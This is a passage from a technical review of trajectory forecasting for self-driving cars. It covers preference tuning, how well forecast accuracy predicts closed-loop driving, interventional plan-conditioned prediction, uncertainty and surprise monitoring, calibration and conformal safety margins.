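| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| AI preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Copying the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Copying, plus human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Copying, plus AI preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Xu and colleagues report a 12 per cent rise in the score for the last version, but more than half of it came from copying the paths that people rated highest. Using AI preferences alone increased the error by about a fifth. Human preferences produced the most accurate paths, while AI preferences produced the best score. Gemini's judgments of traffic also call for caution, because Jing and colleagues found, in tests they added later, that several AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled to tell which way a pedestrian was moving.

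Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, used no human raters. They generated 64 versions of each recorded scene and ranked them by how closely they matched the recording in features such as collisions, clearance and speed. Training on these rankings raised a realism score from 0.721 to 0.739, while the best-of-several displacement error rose slightly, from 1.398 to 1.413 metres. Ranking the versions by displacement error instead reduced the error to 1.379 metres but lowered realism to 0.714. Training on too few rankings also made the model less realistic than it had been before this training.

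These gains are hard to interpret. Cornelisse (2025), in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, asks how much better a score of 0.78 on this benchmark is than 0.76. Tian and Goel acknowledge that a better match in their ranking does not always mean that people would prefer the result.

### Preferred driving and expected driving

Preferences have the same weakness as driving rules when used to forecast what other people will do. If raters reject a path in which an oncoming driver cuts a corner, training on their answers makes the model treat corner-cutting as less likely. *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that preference methods shift a model's whole range of outputs towards the preferred behaviour. This shift may suit a planner better than a forecasting model.

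People may not prefer safer driving either. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tuned a planner to match people's driving styles, using aggressive driving as their example. They aimed to keep the paths within safety limits, but *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises the method for not explicitly considering safety.

Cao and colleagues' question about realism is better suited to training a forecasting model. But a labeller who must choose the most realistic of five scenes will usually pick an ordinary one, and training then ranks the other four lower, even if one shows a rare mistake that drivers do make. If labellers were asked separately whether each scene could happen and how often, a developer could keep the rare mistake in the forecast at a low probability.

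## What happens when a planner relies on the forecasts

People can judge whether a forecast looks plausible, but they can't tell from it how a planner would drive. So researchers put different forecasting models into the same simulated car and compare how it drives with each. The car often drives no better with models that score well on recorded traffic than with much cruder ones.

### Error on recordings and error on the road

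*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of this mismatch to a "dynamics gap". On the road, unlike in a recording, a forecast affects what the car does, and other people respond to the car. If a model wrongly predicts that a cyclist will pull out, the car brakes, the driver behind brakes too, and the model must forecast a scene that was never in the recording.

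Tran and colleagues tested eight forecasting models in SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real road layouts with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The models ranged from a rule that every road user keeps a constant velocity to neural networks that use map data. They ran each model with two planners, RVO, which treats a forecast as certain, and DESPOT, which allows for uncertainty. The planners controlled only the car's speed along a set route. The driving score combined average speed, smoothness and the share of time spent within 1 metre of another road user. The researchers counted these near misses because collisions were rare with DESPOT, so the results provide little evidence about crashes.

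Average displacement error on recorded scenes had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner. Unfamiliar traffic cannot explain this mismatch, because all the models had trained on data from the same simulator. When the researchers measured error during the drives themselves, lower error correlated with better driving. They calculate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77 per cent of the mismatch with RVO and 70 per cent with DESPOT.

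Those percentages appear to mean that the correlation between error and driving score moved from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO, and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT, where −1 would be a perfect match. With only eight models, a correlation between about −0.71 and +0.71 could easily be chance, so the DESPOT result is weak. The percentages also overlap. By the same method, giving a model credit for offering several forecasts accounts for 70 per cent of the mismatch with RVO, which brings the total to well over 100 per cent.

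Computing time also mattered. When DESPOT planned in real time, the constant-velocity rule, which ignores the road, scored 0.753, and LaneGCN, a network that takes 24 times as long to run, scored 0.637. When the simulator ran about 30 times slower, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742. Most of LaneGCN's disadvantage therefore came from its slowness, but it did not beat the constant-velocity rule even with ample time.

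Da and colleagues compared scenes instead of models. They ran one planner through 9,059 nuScenes scenes with each of three learned forecasting models and checked whether the car drove better in the scenes where the model's error was lower. The table gives the correlations.

| Correlation of low displacement error with | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
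| Jerky driving | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Collisions | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Overall driving score | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |

The car drove worse where the forecasts were more accurate. Open roads are a more likely explanation than any harm from accuracy, because traffic moves faster there, which makes forecast errors in metres larger, and the driving is easier. The row on collisions matters most for safety, and it shows almost no relationship with forecast accuracy.

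Da and colleagues propose a different score, which rewards accuracy in simple scenes and variety in dangerous ones:

$$\text{Score} = P_c \cdot \text{GAD} - (1 - P_c)\cdot \text{ADE}$$

$P_c$ is a separate network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and GAD measures the area over which the forecasts spread. The combined score correlates with overall driving in the right direction for all three models (0.22, 0.27 and 0.18), but explains only 3 to 7 per cent of the variation between scenes. Spread alone correlated at +0.61 for AutoBot and −0.59 for the other two. One reason may be that GAD does not measure whether forecasts are plausible, so a model can raise it by adding futures that no driver would expect.

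Counting collisions is also a coarse way to compare drives, because a car that misses a pedestrian by a hand's width counts as safe. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, present FutureRisk, which scores a drive from 0 to 1 by how close it came to an unsafe situation and for how long. On a dataset with labelled crashes, FutureRisk separated crashes from safe drives better than older measures did. They then compared four planners on 13 to 15 clips of a single type of scenario, in which the other road users followed fixed paths. Both FutureRisk and the collision rate ranked a planner called TCP safest and AD-MLP second. AD-MLP uses only the car's own motion, so it cannot forecast what other road users will do.

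Of the other two planners, UniAD had the lower average risk (0.382 against 0.423) and VAD had the lower collision rate. Luo and colleagues attribute almost all of the difference in risk to one clip, in which UniAD crashes and VAD comes within 3.4 metres of another road user, but they removed that clip only from VAD's average. The two drives have nearly the same risk score in the clip, 0.962 and 0.975, and removing it from both averages leaves about 0.34 for UniAD and 0.38 for VAD, so the difference remains. The clip matters more for the collision rate, since one crash in 15 clips adds almost 7 percentage points. The samples are too small to show which planner is safer, and the comparison did not measure forecasting error, so it cannot link safer driving to better forecasts.

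### Planners with perfect forecasts

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a planner's forecasts become correct, which correlations alone don't show. They used nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives, and ran each planner with its own forecasts, with the true future movements of the ten nearest road users, and with no forecasts. They tested the planners on 1,118 scenes of mostly ordinary driving and on 80 hard scenes with jaywalkers, parked vehicles in the way and lane changes in dense traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine collisions, progress, comfort and other measures.

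| Planner | Ordinary: own | Ordinary: perfect | Ordinary: none | Hard: own | Hard: perfect | Hard: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| PDM-Closed (constant velocity) | 92.3 | – | 40.3 | 41.9 | – | 30.6 |

Perfect forecasts barely helped planners in ordinary scenes and lowered their scores in hard ones. In one example, DTPP hit a pedestrian when it had the true future but not when it used its own inaccurate forecast. Still, every planner did worse without its own forecasts. This comparison may exaggerate their value because the researchers removed forecasts by setting the predicted positions to zero, which a trained planner might not treat as missing information.

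With perfect forecasts, DTPP had significantly fewer collisions in the hard scenes, even though its overall score fell by 12 points. DIPP's collision results got worse. A learned planner may do worse with perfect forecasts because it has adapted to the typical errors in its own.

Another reason is that a forecast can help only if the planner has a better path to switch to. Distelzweig and colleagues show one scene in which the car had to change lanes several times to reach its goal, but none of the four learned methods they illustrate proposed any lane changes. When they gave PDM-Closed a wider choice of paths, its score in the hard scenes rose from 41.9 to 63.7, even though it still assumed everyone else would keep a constant velocity.

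Evidence from inside driving models is more favourable to forecasting. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained simple readouts on the models' internal signals to find out what each model predicted other vehicles would do. When wrong predictions were replaced with correct ones, the plans often improved, and the models' internal representations contained fewer collisions. This result measures a change in the plan, not in the safety of a completed drive, but it suggests that a correct forecast helps when it reaches the planner in a form the planner has learned to use. In near-collisions, the models also attended to the critical vehicle too late, a fault that would barely show in an average over all vehicles.

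### Forecasts that depend on the car's own plan

A forecast that leaves out the car's plan can make the car too cautious. In dense traffic, there may be no gap long enough to merge into unless somebody makes room, and if the model never predicts that anyone will, the car will keep waiting. Plan-conditioned forecasts address this by accounting for how other people react to what the car does.

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, several of them at Waymo, trained an early model of this kind. During training, the model usually received the path that one vehicle went on to take, as if it were that vehicle's plan, and forecast how the vehicles around it would move. This lowered the average error, weighted by each forecast's probability, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, or 10 per cent. The error of the best of six forecasts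 fell by only 3 per cent.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) then reported in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* that such forecasts also improved planning. However, they judged plans mainly by how close the plans came to human drivers' paths. Those drivers had chosen their paths while watching how others behaved, which is also why the forecasts can mislead.

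### The driver who was already slowing

Suppose a self-driving car is trying to cross a junction ahead of an approaching car. In recordings of 100 such encounters between human drivers, the approaching driver is already slowing in 50. The driver who wants to cross goes ahead in 90 per cent of those 50 encounters but in only 10 per cent of the other 50. When that driver goes ahead, the approaching driver always yields if already slowing, and yields 20 per cent of the time if not.

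| Approaching driver | Encounters | Person goes | Person goes and driver yields | Driver would yield if the car always went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Not slowing | 50 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 46 | 60 |

The expression $P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go})$ is the probability that the approaching driver yields in encounters where somebody was observed to go. The expression $P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{go}))$ is the probability that the driver yields if the car goes regardless of what that driver is doing. With $s$ standing for whether the driver is slowing,

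$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go}) = \sum_s P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go}, s)\,P(s \mid \text{go}) = 1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.92$$

$$P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{go})) = \sum_s P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go}, s)\,P(s) = 1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

The calculations differ only in how they weight drivers who were slowing and drivers who weren't. People mostly go when it is safe, so the encounters where they went contain few drivers who weren't slowing. A planner that relied on the 92 per cent figure would expect the other driver to keep coming in 8 per cent of cases, but if the car always went, the other driver would actually keep coming in 40 per cent.

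A model whose inputs include the slowing avoids this mistake by making separate forecasts, 100 per cent for a driver who is slowing and 20 per cent for one who isn't. The problem remains if people respond to something missing from the inputs, such as a nod or a wave, or if the slowing begins after the model has made its forecast.

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) studies forecasts that another car will slow down. In recorded traffic, a driver who accelerates across a junction has usually done so because the other car had just begun to slow. If a model receives the first driver's whole recorded path as a "plan", it can therefore use the acceleration as evidence that the other car must have slowed. In effect, it forecasts the other driver as if that driver knew the plan in advance.

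The difference shows up when the forecast is written out moment by moment. Let $h_t$ be the state of the human-driven car at time $t$ and $r_t$ that of the self-driving car, with $<t$ meaning everything earlier. Then

$$p(h_{1:T} \mid do(r_{1:T})) = \prod_{t} p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, r_{<t})$$

$$p(h_{1:T} \mid r_{1:T}) \propto \prod_{t} p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, r_{<t})\; p(r_t \mid h_{<t}, r_{<t})$$

The extra factor in the second line is the probability that a person in the self-driving car's place would have made each move. People rarely accelerate towards a driver who isn't slowing, so this factor is tiny for futures in which the other driver fails to yield, and the forecast gives those futures almost no probability.

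Tang and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 m/s and the self-driving car at 5 m/s, so the self-driving car would normally give way. Instead, it accelerates hard to 10 m/s. The ordinary plan-conditioned forecast predicts that the other driver always yields and the cars never collide. In 10,000 simulated runs of the same manoeuvre, however, the other driver brakes much later than forecast and sometimes fails to yield, and in some runs the cars collide.

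### Removing advance knowledge of the plan

The remedy is interventional prediction, in which the model is built so that its forecast for each moment can depend only on what the self-driving car has done up to then. This restriction is needed because nobody can react to a manoeuvre before it starts.

Tang and colleagues looked for violations in Trajectron++, a network that can take the car's plan as an input. They divided a 6-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds, using the Shapley value, which averages the improvement from revealing one part over every combination of the others. The last two parts come after those 2 seconds and should contribute nothing, but each reduced the final displacement error about a third as much as the first part did. When the researchers blocked a component that summarised the whole plan before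 forecasting began, the contribution of the later parts fell to zero.

The average effects were small, around a centimetre for each later part, but most scenes in the recordings involve little interaction. The danger lies in the few scenes with more interaction, and Tang and colleagues did not drive a car with either version to measure that danger.

Tests on recordings also favour the faulty original version of Trajectron++, so a developer choosing by test scores would keep it. The original did 13 per cent better than a model given no plan on a measure of how much probability it assigned to what happened, while the repaired version did only 5 per cent better. Both versions had 7 per cent lower best-of-six displacement error than the model given no plan.

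The repair doesn't help with cues missing from the model's input. If people go because the other driver waves, and the input doesn't include waving, the model will still learn to overestimate how often drivers who are not slowing yield. Tang and colleagues also describe their requirement as only a basic one, because a planner may request forecasts for manoeuvres unlike anything in the recordings.

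### Whether conditioning helps planners

Recent planners tend to use step-by-step models, which are designed so that other road users can't react to the car's plan in advance. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) starts with five possible plans for the car. For each plan, the forecasting model SMART moves every road user forward half a second at a time, and after each step the software replaces the self-driving car's predicted position with the planned one. The researchers call this conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because the other road users respond only to moves the car has already made.

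Two tests compared these forecasts with SMART forecasts that ignore the plan and with forecasts that assume constant velocity. One test used 30 lane-change scenes, and the other used a broader set of scenes in which an earlier planner had performed poorly.

| Forecast | Score, lane changes | Score, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the plan | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| Ignores the plan | 84.7 | 85.5 |
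| Constant velocity | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Conditioning helped with lane changes and made almost no difference elsewhere. The 4.4-point gain came from progress along the route. The car caused no collisions in the lane-change scenes with any of the three forecasts, so the results suggest that conditioning makes a car less hesitant but don't show that it makes the car safer. With 30 scenes, even the gain in progress is uncertain.

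INTERACT also shows how a planner can exploit such a forecast. The planner forecasts how others will react to a plan, then adjusts the plan without making a new forecast. A penalty keeps the adjusted plan close to the original. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the car made more progress but kept a safe time gap less often (down 6.3 points in the difficult scenes and 6.7 in the lane changes), because the planner was still relying on reactions forecast for the original plan.

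The same comparison includes two versions of an earlier planner, BIBeR. One uses learned, reactive forecasts throughout. The other first filters the possible plans by assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, then uses reactive forecasts. The filtered version scored 2 to 4.5 points higher on all five sets of scenes with reported results for both. This suggests that it helps to check a plan against the possibility that nobody makes room. Methods that plan around several possible reactions take this idea further.

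An explicit forecast may not be necessary for a high score. TerraZero, which learned to drive by practising against copies of itself and makes no separate forecasts, had the best results on nuPlan's ordinary scenes and on the 80 hard ones. INTERACT did better on the full set of 335 hard scenes, scoring 79.1 to TerraZero's 71.3.

### How far simulated drivers can be trusted

All these driving scores depend on how the simulated road users behave. In the nuPlan tests, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car does. Once the self-driving car has moved into a lane, the simulated driver behind will make room, so a forecast that people make room is nearly always right. No simulated driver behaves like the highway driver whom Zhan and colleagues saw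 resist a merge for around 20 seconds. Conditioning could therefore improve lane changes more in nuPlan than on a real road.

Learned drivers can be more varied, but they also have faults. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) make plan-conditioned forecasts by simulating each surrounding vehicle with a learned driver. They compared two ways of training these drivers on recordings from 11 busy locations. One trained them to copy people's actions directly, and the other also rewarded them for behaviour that a second network could not distinguish from the recordings. The table gives the results after 10 seconds.

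| Training | Position error (root mean square) | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 14.35 m | 10.61% | 5.88% |
| Reward for realism | 13.63 m | 0.65% | 0.23% |

Position error differs by only 5 per cent, while the collision rate differs by a factor of 16, so displacement error is also a poor guide to how often simulated drivers crash. Even the better simulated drivers crash far too often. At a collision rate of 0.65 per cent every 10 seconds, each would crash about every 26 minutes. They are also more law-abiding than real drivers in one respect, because Konstantinidis and colleagues left out situations in which they could not assign a vehicle a route, such as when it made an illegal turn. The simulation has no pedestrians or cyclists, and the researchers did not test a planner in it.

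Tran and colleagues acknowledge that drivers in their simulator react differently from real ones. This is most serious when the simulated drivers and the forecasts share a mistake. In the junction example, suppose that both came from models that had learned the 92 per cent figure. A car that always went would meet 40 drivers in every 100 who kept coming on a real road, but only 8 in the simulated test, so the forecast would wrongly appear accurate.

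## Warnings and statistical guarantees for unreliable forecasts

Real traffic can expose forecasting mistakes that a simulator misses because it shares them. Within a second or two of making a forecast, a moving car can detect what the other driver did. It can then adjust how much it relies on the next forecast, and slow down or keep more distance if the last few were poor. Developers can also use recordings to calculate in advance the margin of error each forecast needs. Both approaches work much better for common errors than for rare ones.

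### Uncertainty scores

The simplest warning uses only the forecast's own probabilities. If a model gives four manoeuvres almost equal probabilities, the one it ranks highest is quite likely to be wrong. Entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_z p_z \log p_z$, measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero when one manoeuvre has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, trained five copies of a network from different random starting points, which let them separate two sources of uncertainty. If $p_k$ is the set of probabilities from copy $k$, then

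$$\underbrace{H\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H[p_k]}_{\text{within each copy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose two copies of a forecasting model predict whether a car will turn at a junction. If both give it a 50 per cent chance of turning, the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.69 nats. None of it comes from disagreement between the copies, because both forecasts reflect that the driver could plausibly do either. If one copy gives a 100 per cent chance of turning and the other gives zero, the total is still 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement, which suggests that the scene is unlike those in the training data.

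The researchers trained the network on data from one Chinese junction and checked whether its uncertainty was higher when it predicted the wrong manoeuvre. The best uncertainty score was higher for a randomly chosen wrong prediction than for a randomly chosen right one 92 per cent of the time. With a single copy of the network, the best figure was about 87 per cent. At an American junction that the network had never seen, the figure was only 79 per cent, even with five copies.

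The forecasts were less accurate at an unfamiliar junction in Bulgaria than in China, but their average total uncertainty was slightly lower (0.299 against 0.318). Only the disagreement between copies was higher (0.100 against 0.068). However, disagreement was the weakest score for identifying individual mistakes, so a car could need one score to detect an unfamiliar place and another to detect a doubtful forecast.

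Uncertainty scores also work better for some models than for others. Shao and colleagues discarded forecasts, most uncertain first, and measured how quickly the remaining error fell, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Trajectron++ scored 0.73, while PGP, which led the nuScenes benchmark on almost every measure when it came out, scored 0.24. They conclude that uncertainty is promising for detecting failures but "should be used with caution".

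Another approach is to train a second network to estimate the first one's error. In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) trained a forecasting model, froze it, and then trained a small monitor on its internal signals and forecast paths to predict how far each forecast position would be from the true one. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the monitor scored 0.92 at the Chinese junction, compared with 0.89 for five copies of the model, and took less than a third of the computing time. At the Bulgarian junction it scored 0.76. It was also less reliable for pedestrians (0.80) than for cars (0.92).

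The monitor predicts displacement error, which doesn't capture the direction of a mistake. It also learns only from mistakes that occur in the recordings. Neither study connected its warnings to a planner, so neither shows whether the warnings would make a car drive more safely.

### A change in the pattern of errors

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe cases in which accuracy collapses but forecasts still look plausible and the stated uncertainty does not rise. A car can still detect these failures by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened.

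*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as a search for the moment when forecast errors start to follow a different pattern. If $f$ is the usual distribution of errors and $g$ the distribution after the change, a standard method called CUSUM keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

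The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. Suppose errors usually average 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.25, and developers want to detect a rise in the average to 1 metre. With bell-shaped distributions, an error of 1 metre adds 2 to $S_t$ and an error of 0.5 metres subtracts 2. If the threshold is 5, three 1-metre errors in a row trigger the alarm, but one followed by a 0.5-metre error does not. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays warnings.

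Developers rarely know what prediction errors will look like in conditions they haven't met. Guo and Su's method provides guarantees on detection delay and the rate of false alarms without needing a detailed description of those errors. It also accounts for the fact that errors in ordinary traffic come in runs instead of independently. It detected changes sooner than earlier methods on three sets of driving recordings.

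These alarms are better suited to lasting changes than to sudden ones, because the error in a 3-second forecast is unknown until 3 seconds later. A driver who runs a red light may have crossed the junction by then, so a monitor meant to catch this needs to check much shorter forecasts. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a new road layout as an example of a lasting change, and stresses that detection is only one part of monitoring a system.

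### Measuring surprise

Surprise measures can react to a single manoeuvre. Three Waymo researchers, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, compared where a vehicle is now with where a forecasting model had expected it to be a second earlier. The traditional measure, surprisal, is $-\log P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. They propose a replacement called Residual Information:

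$$h(x) = \log\frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}$$

This compares what happened with the most probable outcome. Suppose a model forecasts what an oncoming car will do at a junction.

| What the car does | Forecast probability | Surprisal | Residual Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 90% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Turns | 9% | 2.41 | 2.30 |
| Reverses | 1% | 4.61 | 4.50 |

The two measures differ more when the model is unsure. If six paths are equally likely, none of them should surprise anybody, but surprisal is 1.79 whichever one the driver takes, while Residual Information is zero. Residual Information also works directly on a continuous range of positions, whereas surprisal depends on how finely the developer divides the road.

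A second new measure, Antithesis, compares two forecasts of the same moment, one made 2 seconds ago and one made now. It counts only increases in the probability of outcomes that were previously unlikely. If a car on a highway has its indicator on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to turn it off. The forecast changes when it becomes clear which is true, but Antithesis does not count this change because neither outcome was unlikely in the earlier forecast. Antithesis can also respond early to hard braking, which changes a car's expected position before it has much effect on its current one.

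Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrate the measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly while turning right. Two chosen events can't show how often the measures would raise false alarms. The researchers also leave open how to filter out surprises that don't matter, such as a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road.

The measure may be high because the other driver did something odd or because the model forecast something that no competent driver would expect. For example, if a model fails to account for a bend and forecasts that a car will leave the road, the measure will rise when the car follows the bend. Either cause is a reason for the self-driving car to be careful, but only a bad forecast shows that the model is not human-consistent. Developers could find such forecasts by showing people the scenes with the highest values and asking whether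 the other driver surprised them.

So far Waymo has used surprise mainly to study and evaluate driving, although Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest that cars could also compute it on board. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, use it to measure how quickly people respond to danger. Real traffic often offers no obvious moment from which to measure, so they measure from when surprising evidence first appears. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) released research code for a related model of how a competent human would respond, which the company offers as a benchmark for automated driving.

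### Allowing for more when confidence falls

A warning is useful only if the car acts on it. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) enlarges the region the car must avoid as confidence in the forecast falls. Set-based prediction also widens its regions when somebody breaks an assumed rule, but this method does so gradually and needs no list of rules.

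The forecasting model, Trajectron++, predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as an expected value $\mu$ with a spread $\Sigma$. The software considers two possibilities. Either the model is reliable and the spread is right ($\beta = 1$), or it is unreliable and the spread should be much wider ($\beta = \beta_{\text{low}}$). The software begins with a belief $b$ of 50 per cent in each. After observing the driver's actual action $u$, it updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule:

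$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{f(u;\, \mu,\, \Sigma/\beta)\; b(\beta)}{\sum_{\tilde\beta} f(u;\, \mu,\, \Sigma/\tilde\beta)\; b(\tilde\beta)}$$

Here $f$ is the height of the bell curve at the observed action. Suppose the model predicts that a car will hold its speed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and $\beta_{\text{low}}$ is 0.04, so the wider curve has a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s². If the car then accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the wider curve is about 15 times higher at that point, and belief that the model is reliable drops from 50 to 6 per cent.

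The software next averages the two values of $\beta$, weighted by belief, which gives about 0.10. Dividing the original variance by this average raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 1.6 m/s². Over 3 seconds, an acceleration of one standard deviation would take the car 7.1 metres from its expected position instead of 2.3 metres.

The software takes a range of possible actions from the wider spread and finds every position the other car could reach with them in the next 3 seconds. It adds a margin of 1.5 metres, and the self-driving car brakes if its path enters the resulting region. Computing these regions from scratch is too slow for driving, so a neural network learns them beforehand and can check for a collision in about 4 milliseconds. At each step, the software also mixes a little of the original 50:50 belief back in, which helps confidence recover once the forecasts improve.

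Nakamura and Bansal tested this in simulation on two scenes from nuScenes. In one, a self-driving car approached a junction at 21 m/s while a stopped car in the rightmost lane began a U-turn. Trajectron++ forecast that the other car would stay still or move off slowly.

| | Forecast alone | With the confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stop line when the car detected the danger | 10.49 m | 52.46 m |
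| Braking | 10 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| Result | Collision | Stopped safely |

The difference is 2 seconds of warning. In the other scene, a driver moved off from a stop sign too early. Trajectron++ had predicted that the car would stay put because the cars around it did. The confidence estimate let the self-driving car detect the danger 47.8 metres from the stop line instead of 5.83 metres, and again avoid a crash.

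The researchers picked both scenes because such manoeuvres are rare in the data, and tuned $\beta_{\text{low}}$ by hand so that the car drove safely in both. The comparison also starts from a narrow forecast. At full confidence, the range for each action covered only the middle 7.5 per cent of the forecast's probability, and even at the lowest confidence it covered only about 41 per cent. A planner that always used the wider range might have braked just as early, though it would presumably also have braked unnecessarily more often. Nakamura and Bansal did not test such a planner or count unnecessary stops, so the results show that the method can work but not how it compares with always using the wider range.

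### Calibration and safer planning

Nakamura and Bansal correct a forecast's spread while driving. Developers can also improve a model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often events occur, during training. When a forecast position has a bell-shaped spread in two dimensions, the probability that the person will be within $r$ standard deviations of it should be

$$P(d \le r) = 1 - e^{-r^2/2}$$

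If a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast is well calibrated, the person's actual position will fall within one standard deviation of the predicted mean 39 per cent of the time, within two 86 per cent of the time and within three 99 per cent of the time. If the 86 per cent region contains the person only two-thirds of the time, the model is overconfident and a planner that relies on it will pass too close. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) found an error of about this size in one pedestrian model, Social-LSTM.

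They trained four models on each of four sets of pedestrian recordings, first in the usual way and then with a penalty for departing from the formula. They then had a simulated robot cross the recorded crowds using each version. Calibration improved with the penalty in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Of those 15, the robot reached its goal more often in ten, less often in four and equally often in one. Its route was longer in all 15.

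The table shows three of the comparisons, with results from the usual training before the arrow. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual percentages.

| Model and recordings | Calibration error | Average displacement error | Reached the goal | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTIGCN, ETH | 15.7 → 6.0 points | 1.14 → 3.25 m | 80% → 91% | 15.8 → 20.6 m |
| Social-STGCNN, UNIV | 13.2 → 5.6 points | 0.72 → 0.66 m | 71% → 85% | 28.1 → 28.5 m |
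| VLSTM, HOTEL | 10.6 → 7.2 points | 0.36 → 0.37 m | 91% → 89% | 9.9 → 10.6 m |

In the first row, the robot did better even though displacement error nearly tripled, because the planner had a more accurate estimate of how wrong the forecasts might be. However, the 11-point rise represents only about five of 44 scenarios, and a small robot moving among pedestrians is very different from a car in traffic. The study supports a modest link between calibration and safer planning.

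Good calibration on average can also hide serious errors. Suppose oncoming drivers turn across the self-driving car's path at 20 of 1,000 junctions, and a model forecasts a 2 per cent chance every time. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but if 18 of the 20 turns happened at the 100 junctions where the oncoming driver had stopped with an indicator on, the true chance at those junctions was 18 per cent. A competent driver would be more careful there, so a human-consistent forecast would have to distinguish those junctions from the others.

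### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of putting a margin around any model's forecasts, with a guarantee of how often the truth will fall inside. It doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it as follows:

1. Set aside $K$ recorded scenes that the model did not train on, and choose an acceptable failure rate $\delta$.
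2. Forecast each scene and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest, and add infinity to the end of the list.
4. Take the error at position $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. While driving, draw a circle with this radius around each forecast and keep the car out of it.

With 99 scenes and a failure rate of 5 per cent, $p$ is 95, so the circle's radius is the 95th smallest error, for example 1.8 metres. The guarantee holds because the error in a new scene of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. With only 15 scenes, $p$ would be 16, which is the position of the infinity at the end of the list, so there would be too little data to set any limit.

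A drive involves many forecasts, and the chance that at least one fails grows with their number. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the allowed failure rate by the number of time steps. In a simulated junction with four pedestrians, a 95 per cent guarantee over 30 steps allowed a failure rate of only 0.17 per cent at each step. That rate set the radius at the second-largest error in the 1,500 scenes set aside.

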